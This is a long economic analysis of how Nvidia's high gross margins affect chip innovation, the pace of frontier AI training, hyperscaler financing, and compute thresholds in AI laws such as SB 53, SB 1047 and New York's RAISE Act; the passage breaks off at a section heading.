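The case for high margins is stronger for orders to suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has promised suppliers $390 billion. Most of that is the future cost of making products, which sales would cover at any reasonable margin. But profit matters if demand falls and Nvidia has to pay for parts it can't use. A $50 billion loss would equal about two months of operating income at the October rate, but more than seven months at a 50% margin. Nvidia would probably order more cautiously if it were less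 profitable.

### The reward for a better chip

A company with plenty of cash will still drop a research project that it doesn't expect to cover its cost. Suppose the hypothetical monopolist from the chapter on supply, whose chips cost $10,000 each to make, has a chip that will soon be worthless. A replacement costs $20 billion to develop and has a 50% chance of working. At a price of $40,000 per chip, a successful replacement earns $90 billion before development costs, so expected earnings are $45 billion and the company goes ahead. At $20,000, expected earnings are $25 billion, which still covers development. At a 24% margin, a successful replacement earns only $18 billion, so expected earnings are $9 billion and the company drops the project even if it has the money.

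If customers had no alternative, the old chip would go on earning $60 billion. At $40,000, the new chip would add $30 billion if it worked, for an expected gain of $15 billion, and the company would be better off selling the old one. A high margin that is safe from competition can therefore weaken the incentive to innovate, and a rival that made the old chip worthless would restore that incentive.

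The effect of a lower margin on research also depends on what lowers it. If a competitor lowers it, Nvidia can lose sales whenever its chips fall behind, and the competitor does research of its own. A legal limit on gross margin wouldn't have either effect, and it might encourage waste, because at a 50% limit each additional dollar of production cost would allow Nvidia another dollar of gross profit.

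Expected profits also help Nvidia hire, because it pays employees partly in shares. Nvidia reported that its official operating expenses in the October 2025 quarter were $1.6 billion higher than its adjusted figure, mostly because the official figure includes those shares. If investors expected lower profits, the shares would be worth less, and Nvidia would have to pay its engineers more in cash.

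### How fast the chips have improved

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. For each characteristic, such as price or theoretical peak speed, they fitted a straight line to its logarithm against release year, and the slope gives a constant annual growth rate. The table leaves out the extra speed that newer chips gain by skipping zeros. Including it would raise the growth of 16-bit speed from 62% to 73% a year.

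| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Speed, 32-bit | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | About 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | About 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 5% | About 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years (arithmetic) |

Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip because prices have risen. The gap is similar for the fastest GPU of each year, with speed growing 69% a year and price growing 23%. Part of the price increase covers the additional silicon and more expensive memory in newer GPUs, and the study doesn't separate these costs from profit. Memory bandwidth has also grown much more slowly than speed, so some of the additional speed may be lost while processors wait for data.

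Other estimates of progress per dollar are somewhat lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a figure of 30% a year from Epoch AI, which covered a wider range of devices and analysed specialised AI circuits separately. They also cite Baily and colleagues, who found that the cost of compute fell by 24% a year, equivalent to 32% more compute per dollar. That estimate included gaming cards but not the specialised circuits. Cottier and colleagues used a rate that comes to 38% a year to estimate how fast chips lose value.

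The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best data-center GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of their per-dollar analysis. A launch price can also differ from what buyers pay in a shortage.

Some of the largest speed improvements came when Nvidia was much less profitable than it is now. In 2016 it added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. But Nvidia can't repeat these improvements, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue, because shorter number formats and packages that join several chips are likely to bring diminishing returns. If further improvements need more research, past progress on smaller budgets is a poor guide to their cost.

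AMD's progress also suggests that a company can build fast chips without Nvidia's profits. In 2017, Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's by advertised speed. If AMD's chips sustain 55% of their advertised speed and Nvidia's 75%, as in the earlier comparison, AMD's was about 18% slower in practice (own calculation). But catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which designs work.

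### Intel with and without AMD

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds up innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that concentrated markets innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the question in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, using the PC processor industry, which resembles Nvidia's. Intel and AMD made 95% of the processors sold.

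In their model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. More research raises its chance of improving its chips by one step, which is a 20% gain in quality. A company that is behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Consumers decide each quarter whether to replace the processor they own or wait for a better or cheaper one. Goettler and Gordon chose parameters that brought the model's prices, market shares, research spending and innovation close to the real figures for 1993 to 2004. They then simulated the industry both with AMD and as if it had never existed.

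| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Gross margin (arithmetic) | 77% | 85% |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Chance per quarter that the best chip moves up a rung | 60% | 62% |
| Improvement per year (arithmetic) | 55% | 58% |

Without AMD, innovation would have been 4.2% faster, but consumers would have been about $12 billion a year worse off because prices would have been 50% higher. At these rates, a monopolist would take 23 years to catch up with the quality per dollar of a market with competition (own calculation, holding both average prices fixed). Consumers' gains and profits combined would have been about 1% higher under the monopoly.

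Intel innovates more without AMD because processors last. It still has to compete with the chips it has already sold, so new ones must be much better to sell. It also keeps more of what customers will pay for the improvement.

Nvidia's market differs from Intel's in ways that could reverse this result. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older computer. Buyers of AI chips are mostly adding to what they have. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and cloud companies still rent out six-year-old A100s. Goettler and Gordon found that if enough new buyers enter the market, two competitors innovate more than a monopolist, because the monopolist has less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. They found the same when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. A frontier developer with limited electricity fits that description better than a home computer buyer.

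Other simulations are more favourable to Nvidia. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a second company as strong as Intel, the average price fell to $147, but the best chip improved by only about 44% a year because price competition reduced the return on research. Consumers were still about 5% better off than under the monopoly. In another simulation, consumers did slightly better when AMD was shut out of 40% of the market than when it could compete everywhere.

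The study doesn't cover a fall in margin to 50%, since the gross margin was still about 71% with two equally strong companies (own calculation). The model also assumes companies can make as many chips as customers order. In a shortage, Nvidia has another reason to innovate, because a faster chip earns more from the same wafer. The study therefore shows that a monopolist can innovate faster than two competitors, but not whether Nvidia would.

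### How long would faster progress take to pay off?

Suppose high margins make compute cost 1.4 times as much as it otherwise would, close to the effect of the break-even margin calculated earlier, but also make compute per dollar grow faster. The high-margin supplier catches up after

years = ln(1.4) ÷ [ln(1 + faster growth) − ln(1 + slower growth)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the faster rate is 40.8% a year, the trend for Nvidia's GPUs, and the slower rate is 35.8%, this takes 9.3 years.

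At that point a dollar buys the same compute from either supplier, but the customer has bought less for nine years. With a constant yearly budget, the customer's total compute takes about 12 years to catch up. The table gives both results for different slowdowns, and shows how long a chip generation that normally takes a year would take at the slower rate (own calculation, assuming that the GPU trend applies to the whole cost of compute).

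| Growth lost at the lower margin | Time between generations | Same compute per dollar | Same total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 12.5 months | 24 years | 26 years |
| 5 points | 13.4 months | 9 years | 12 years |
| 10 points | 15.3 months | 4.6 years | 7 years |
| 20 points | 21.7 months | 2.2 years | 4 years |

If Nvidia's progress slowed by the same proportion as Intel's did with AMD in the market, its rate of progress would fall by about two percentage points, and a developer would need more than 20 years to make up the compute it lost to a high margin. The slowdown with two equally strong companies would lower Nvidia's rate by about nine points, close to the third row. A developer whose budget grows quickly would recover its loss sooner, because it buys most of its compute in the later years. If its budget grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues estimate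 for training costs, its total compute would catch up after about five and a half years in the third row.

High margins can therefore pay for themselves within the life of a chip if they prevent a slowdown of ten points or more. A slowdown that large seems unlikely at a 50% margin, because Nvidia would still have plenty of money for research and a large reward for success. It is much more plausible at a 24% margin, because Nvidia could pay for its current research but would earn nothing from it.

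## How much has Nvidia's margin slowed frontier training?

Nvidia's margin has probably delayed frontier training by at most about three months, and in some years by almost nothing. At a lower margin, the same money would have bought 1.28 to 1.49 times as much compute, but frontier training compute has grown so quickly that developers reached that amount a few months later anyway. When suppliers had no more chips to sell, a lower price couldn't have given the industry more compute.

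### Turning a price into months

Suppose frontier training compute grows g-fold a year, and a lower margin would have made every training run k times as large. A developer that pays the higher price reaches the larger size t years later, where g^t = k. Solving for t gives

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If k is 1.28 and g is 5, the delay is 0.247 ÷ 1.609 = 0.153 years, or 1.8 months. This table gives the delay in months for the three earlier values of k, calculated for a data center where Nvidia's products are 44% of the cost (own calculation).

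| New gross margin | k | Fivefold growth | Fourfold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 24% | 1.42 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 1.49 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The first row is the most realistic, because Nvidia would earn no profit in the other two. If Nvidia's products made up 71% of the cost, as its own projections imply, a 50% margin would save 3.3 months at fivefold growth and 5.7 months at 2.5-fold growth. A developer that rents from a cloud company might save only one month at fivefold growth if that company kept part of the price cut.

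### How fast has training compute grown?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, but there is little data on recent models. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There appears to be no published growth estimate for the closed models of 2026, so using a fivefold rate for this year means extrapolating from older models.

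Other measures have grown more slowly. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has increased 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has risen faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

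Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while, because developers can train for longer and take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), and the delay from a 50% margin would rise from 1.8 months to 2.3.

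Most of the growth in training compute has come from developers spending more. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper compute contributes a factor of only about 1.4 to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute (5 ÷ 3.5). At these rates, a 1.28-fold gain equals about eight months of compute getting cheaper, but less than two months of growth in training compute (own calculation).

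### A high margin and a rising margin

A constant margin doesn't lower the growth rate of training compute. If it leaves developers with 1.28 times less compute in both 2024 and 2027, training compute still grows by the same factor between those years as it would have without the margin. Every milestone arrives the same number of months late. Growth slows only while the margin is rising, because the price of a chip then falls more slowly than its production cost, or even goes up.

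Nvidia's gross margin rose mostly in 2023. According to its annual reports, the margin was 64.9% in fiscal 2022, which ended in January 2022, 56.9% in fiscal 2023 and 72.7% in fiscal 2024. It has since fluctuated without a clear trend. Nvidia reported an adjusted margin of 75.5% in fiscal 2025 and 71.3% in fiscal 2026, and the H20 charge explains part of that fall. The official quarterly margin was 74.6%, 72.4% and 74.8% for the quarters ending in October 2024, July 2025 and October 2026.

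These figures probably overstate how much the markup on accelerators rose. Nvidia wrote down unsold stock in fiscal 2023, which lowered that year's margin, and gaming cards made up much more of its sales then. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's company-wide margin was mostly above 70%.

Even if we take the company-wide figures at face value, the rise in Nvidia's margin had a modest effect. If Nvidia cut its margin from 75% to the fiscal 2022 level, a data center would cost about 13% less, and developers would get 1.14 times as much compute for their money. At the fiscal 2023 margin, they would get 1.23 times as much. If the whole rise happened in one year, it would have reduced that year's growth in compute from 5.7-fold or 6.1-fold to fivefold, adding 1.0 to 1.5 months to the delay that year and nothing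 after that (own calculation).

New chip generations have mattered more than Nvidia's margin. Epoch estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The slow period overlaps with the rise in Nvidia's margin, but a gap between chip generations explains it better. Most of the money was already going to H100s by the middle of 2023, and the H100's price was falling slightly. The later improvement came while Nvidia's margin was between about 72% and 75%, apart from the quarter with the H20 charge.

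### What would developers have done with the savings?

The calculations so far assume that developers would have spent the same amount of money at a lower price. They might instead have spent more, because cheaper compute makes more projects worthwhile, or put some of the savings to another use. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If compute becomes k times cheaper, buyers use k^e times as much. The delay becomes

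delay in years = e × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Spending stays the same if e is 1 and also rises by a factor of k if e is 2. A fixed chip supply has the same effect on the delay as setting e to 0. The table gives delays in months for k between 1.28 and 1.49 (own calculation, with illustrative values of e).

| Response to the lower price | e | Fivefold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more chips available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
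| Developers keep some of the savings | 0.5 | 0.9–1.5 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Spending stays the same | 1 | 1.8–3.0 | 3.2–5.2 |
| Spending rises with k | 2 | 3.7–5.9 | 6.5–10.4 |

The large growth in budgets provides little evidence about e. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Developers' revenue and investors' expectations also rose over this period, so the increase doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a lower price alone.

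Nvidia's margin causes no delay while chip supply is fixed, but this holds only in the short term because lower prices might have led to more capacity later. In the earlier example with invented figures, halving the price led a cautious seller to order a third more chips. At fivefold annual growth, that increase would have saved 2.1 months, and an industry that built two-thirds more capacity would have saved 3.8 months.

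### Was money or supply the limit?

In 2023, the largest buyers had room in their budgets. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow*, a news report, cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that AI infrastructure took 41% of American hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year. Operating cash flow is the money a company's business generates before it invests in buildings and equipment. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, but chip packaging still limited supply, so a lower price would mostly have saved the hyperscalers money. Independent laboratories had less to spend, but any chips they gained would have left fewer for other buyers.

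The case that Nvidia's margin delayed frontier training is strongest for 2024. H100 prices were easing, which suggests that buyers with money could find chips. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, June 2024) called investment a key potential bottleneck, because developers would struggle to raise enough money unless investors expected a good return. By 2025, supply was again a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on chip production that year.

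In 2026, even the hyperscalers began to run short of their own cash. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, using quarterly filings from mid-2023 to early 2026. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%, so if those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, and Amazon was close. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

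These dates are extrapolations. Choosing a different starting quarter moves the combined crossing to anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. Still, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, shows the same trend, falling from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026).

A company that has used up its operating cash flow can still borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and all five hyperscalers remain profitable. By June, they had raised $255 billion from investors in 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

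Anthropic's experience suggests that frontier labs can also raise money on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data-center plans that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for data centers. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee from Broadcom, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

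One objection is that Anthropic got much of this money because Broadcom and Google, which profit from TPUs, took on some of the risk. A laboratory without such partners would find it harder to raise as much. The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck in the AI buildout, in an article introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow heavily to buy chips, so money may well be their main problem even when the best-funded laboratories can't get enough chips.

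In April 2026, Anthropic had too few servers for its paying customers, who faced usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Labs often have to order compute before they know how much demand to expect. Anthropic might have risked a larger order a year earlier if the price had been lower, but a price cut would have come too late once it needed the servers.

With a 50% margin, the delay was probably close to zero in 2023 and 2026, and one to two months at most in 2024 and 2025. These estimates depend on a judgment about which limit applied, and they would be too low if Nvidia could have persuaded its suppliers to build much more capacity in 2023.

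Nvidia's margin has also brought forward the point at which the hyperscalers' capital spending exceeds their operating cash flow. On Epoch's trends, the ratio of the two rises by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). If every data center had cost 22% less, the hyperscalers could have built the same amount and reached that point about nine months later (own calculation). This is an overestimate, because part of their capital spending goes to other things, including their own chips. Even so, it means the margin could matter more for training in 2027 or 2028 if chips become easier to get and investors become less willing to lend.

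### Did Google scale sooner?

The closest comparison is Google, which trains its models on TPUs. If Nvidia's margin were a major obstacle, Google should have been able to scale sooner than OpenAI, which relied mainly on Nvidia.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a clear lead in computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for research, training and running its models. The estimate for DeepMind was 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, that range means DeepMind could have been anywhere from five months behind OpenAI's middle estimate to three months ahead of it (own calculation).

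This comparison is too imprecise to detect the effect of Nvidia's margin. SemiAnalysis's estimate that a TPU costs Google 44% less to own and run than a GB200 implies that Google gets 1.79 times as many chip-hours for the same money (1 ÷ 0.56). If the chips are equally productive, that would put Google only about four months ahead at fivefold annual growth. The comparison is evidence against an advantage of a year or more, but it can't distinguish a four-month advantage from none.

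Google also spread its compute across more uses than OpenAI, which could put nearly all of its compute into its own models. Epoch estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud, which includes outside customers. Google divided the rest between DeepMind and services such as recommendation systems. Its limited allocation of TPU wafers would also have held it back, however little each chip cost.

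Nvidia's prices may even affect how much Google trains. When Google trains its own model on a TPU, it gives up the rent an outside customer would have paid. Expensive Nvidia chips raise that rent, so Google loses more income by training, even though it pays the same for the TPU. If competition made GPUs cheaper, Google might keep more TPUs for itself.

A better test would compare the size, date and budget of each company's largest training runs. Google hasn't published the compute used to train its Gemini models, so outsiders would have to estimate it.

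### Experiments, algorithms and revenue

Cheaper compute would also have let labs run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Even so, the delay may not be much longer than the formula suggests, and a model published in 2025 helps explain why.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how compute affects the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It uses the time horizon measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time. The paper assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It also assumes that efficiency improves as the developer runs more experiments, though new ideas may become harder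 to find.

They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family were nearly the same, so most of the difference came from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line for both families. They estimated a slope of 0.454, so 1.28 times as much training compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 12% with the same algorithms (own calculation).

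More experiments increase that gain. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI implying that 1.28 times as many experiments eventually make algorithms about 1.26 times as efficient, so effective compute would be 1.62 times as high. But by the same relationship, effective compute grows about 23-fold a year when training and experimental compute both grow fivefold, so the gain still equals about 1.8 months of growth (ln(1.62) ÷ ln(23) years, own calculation). If cheaper compute moves both experiments and training forward by 1.8 months, the models that depend on them also arrive 1.8 months sooner.

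The delay is shorter if researchers can improve algorithms without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold (converted from their growth rates). If it improves 3.5-fold a year regardless of how many experiments a developer runs, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, and a k of 1.28 to 1.49 saves only 1.0 to 1.7 months. Researchers who are short of compute may also put more effort into efficiency, which would reduce the delay further.

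There are two better arguments for a larger effect. The first is that a laboratory that can't quite afford a competitive training run may not start one, so a 22% price cut could lead it to do a full run. The average response would then be larger than an e of 1 implies. This would affect how many developers reach the frontier more than how soon the richest one gets there.

The second is compounding, since a developer that trains a better model earlier can earn more from it and spend the revenue on more compute. This would raise the growth rate as well as giving a one-time gain. If cheaper compute raised yearly growth from 5-fold to 5.25-fold, the developer would gain another 1.1 months over three years (own calculation with an invented increase). Compounding would have to be much stronger than that to turn a delay of months into one of years.

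High returns also weaken the argument that expensive compute held developers back. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch. Investors who expect growth like that will probably finance the chips a lab needs at current prices or lower ones. If chips had been cheaper, the lab might have raised less money and bought the same number.

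### What if growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays much longer than a few months, but these result from a slowdown in compute growth. In their model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of research and training compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

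On the historical trend, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they depend on more years of slow growth.

A constant margin can't produce delays like these, because it raises the price of compute only once. Raising Nvidia's margin from zero to 75% makes a data center about 1.49 times as expensive. Slowing growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, would require compute to become another 2.2 times as expensive every year, relative to the old trend.

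The forecast also has weaknesses. It uses one company's spending projections and assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough research to speed up progress without more compute. The assumption about researchers matters little on its own. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they tested only two model families, and measured Llama's time horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models also showed signs of diminishing returns, and allowing for these lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The forecast also assumes that time horizons grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, but METR has since reported faster growth from 2024 on.

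If compute growth slows, Nvidia's margin will delay frontier training by more. Epoch calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If spending stopped growing and training compute rose only 1.5-fold a year through better chips, a k of 1.28 would mean a delay of seven months, and a k of 1.49 a delay of a year (own calculation).

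Memory prices could also slow growth. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or $38 billion if the shortage lasts. Both figures start from a $1.5 billion run in 2026 and assume that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The cost per FLOP falls by 25% a year in the first case and 10% in the second:

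normal prices: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 = $18.5 billion

lasting shortage: $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)^4 = $38.4 billion

If a developer could afford only the $18.5 billion during a lasting shortage, its 2030 run would be less than half as large as planned, and the developer would reach the planned size about a year late (own calculation, assuming its budget keeps growing at the same rate). This delay is longer than the delays from Nvidia's margin because the price difference widens every year.

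The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At Epoch's fivefold rate, the same formula gives about $297 billion or $615 billion. Matsuoka doesn't derive the $1.5 billion starting cost or the 2.5-fold growth rate, and most of the paper is about the cost of running models rather than training them. He wrote it alone and says he developed the calculations and drafts with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The two costs are best read as illustrating how much a few percentage points of yearly price improvement matter.

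A lower margin at Nvidia would help less in this scenario, because memory makers would still charge scarcity prices. Matsuoka estimates that a company designing its own chip to match Rubin would pay $42,000 to $50,000 per chip, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 from an established seller. Memory would still make up 45% to 50% of the chip's component costs.

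## What would cheaper compute do to rules based on compute?

Several laws impose extra rules on AI developers based on how much training compute they use, and export controls use the chip supply chain to limit which countries can easily train large models. If compute became cheaper, more developers would reach the thresholds set in FLOP, and some large runs would fall below the thresholds set in dollars. The supply chain would stay nearly as concentrated as it is now, because Nvidia's rivals depend on the same factories.

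*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full account of why compute suits regulation. Large data centers are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Regulators can also count chips and look up their speeds, and few companies supply them. In figures from 2020 to 2023, TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced under contract, Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-center GPUs, and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines.

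### Thresholds in FLOP and in dollars

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a training cost, above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Unless the developer can rebut that presumption, it must evaluate the model, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

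California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which covers the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer above that threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

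California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had two tests. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill applied to a model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The smallest run that passes both tests is

the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million ÷ cost per FLOP)

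The dollar test therefore has no effect while 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Below that price, it raises the threshold (own calculation):

| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Run that costs $100 million | Threshold with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $100 million | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $25 million | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

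Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $110 million, and a fall in Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% lowers that by 22%, to $86 million. A developer with $90 million could previously train a model with 0.82 × 10^26 FLOP and can now use 1.05 × 10^26, so SB 53 begins to apply to it. If a second developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the cost drops from $121 million to $94 million, so SB 1047 would no longer have applied. The second developer would have stayed above SB 1047's cost threshold if it had spent the savings on a larger run, as frontier developers usually do.

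New York used the same pair of tests in its RAISE Act. The version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) bases the cost of the final training run on average published US cloud prices. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, explains that the dollar test was still in the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, although she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace it.

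The replacement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but drops the compute-cost test. Like California, New York now imposes the heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A revenue test doesn't depend on chip prices, and companies already record their revenue in their accounts. But revenue measures how well a developer can afford the paperwork, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the world's largest models and still avoid the heavier duties, unless its parent company had enough revenue.

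### Which price counts?

Whether a training run crosses a dollar threshold depends on the price used to value its compute, so the choice of price could decide whether a law applies. At the contract rates estimated earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $50 million on GB300 systems, but at Nebius's on-demand rate for a B300 it costs $176 million. The first version of New York's legislation referred to published prices, which would have excluded the prices in most private contracts. SB 1047 referred only to "average market prices" and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the cost.

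Both laws used market prices, so a company that trained on its own cheap chips couldn't have avoided the rules by citing its own costs. A cut in Nvidia's prices would have affected the test only if cloud companies passed it on. Rents rose during the 2026 shortage, so a dollar test would have been more likely to apply to a given run than the year before.

The $100 million figure probably had little effect when California's legislature was considering it. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that 10^26 FLOP of cloud compute would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation used GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With the same chip, hourly price and utilization, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $520 million (arithmetic). If compute per dollar improved by 41% a year, the long-term trend for Nvidia's GPUs, that cost would take almost five years to fall to $100 million.

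After that, the amount of compute needed to reach the dollar threshold would have risen steadily. SB 1047 tied the dollar amount to California's consumer price index, and according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the state agency could have changed the FLOP figure from 2027 but not the dollar one. With 3% inflation and 41% more compute per dollar each year, the dollar threshold's equivalent in FLOP would have grown about 6.5-fold in five years (own calculation). Frontier training compute has grown nearly that much in little more than a year, so the law would have continued to apply to the leading developers while exempting more of those behind them.

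Whether a law should set its threshold in dollars or in FLOP depends on its purpose. A dollar threshold works well if the greatest danger comes from whichever models are the most advanced at the time. If a model with a particular capability stays dangerous however many people can afford it, that favors a FLOP threshold, which would still cover the model as the price of compute falls.

As compute gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP eventually applies to ordinary developers. At $50 million per 10^26 FLOP, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs only $5 million to reach. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, which would cost about $50,000 to reach at the same rate. A few specialised models can be dangerous at that scale, but at that price a regulator can't assume that only large companies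 will reach it.

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A FLOP count does better than a cost estimate on both points, since a developer knows roughly how many operations it has planned but not what cloud compute will cost when training starts.

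### More developers, and better models

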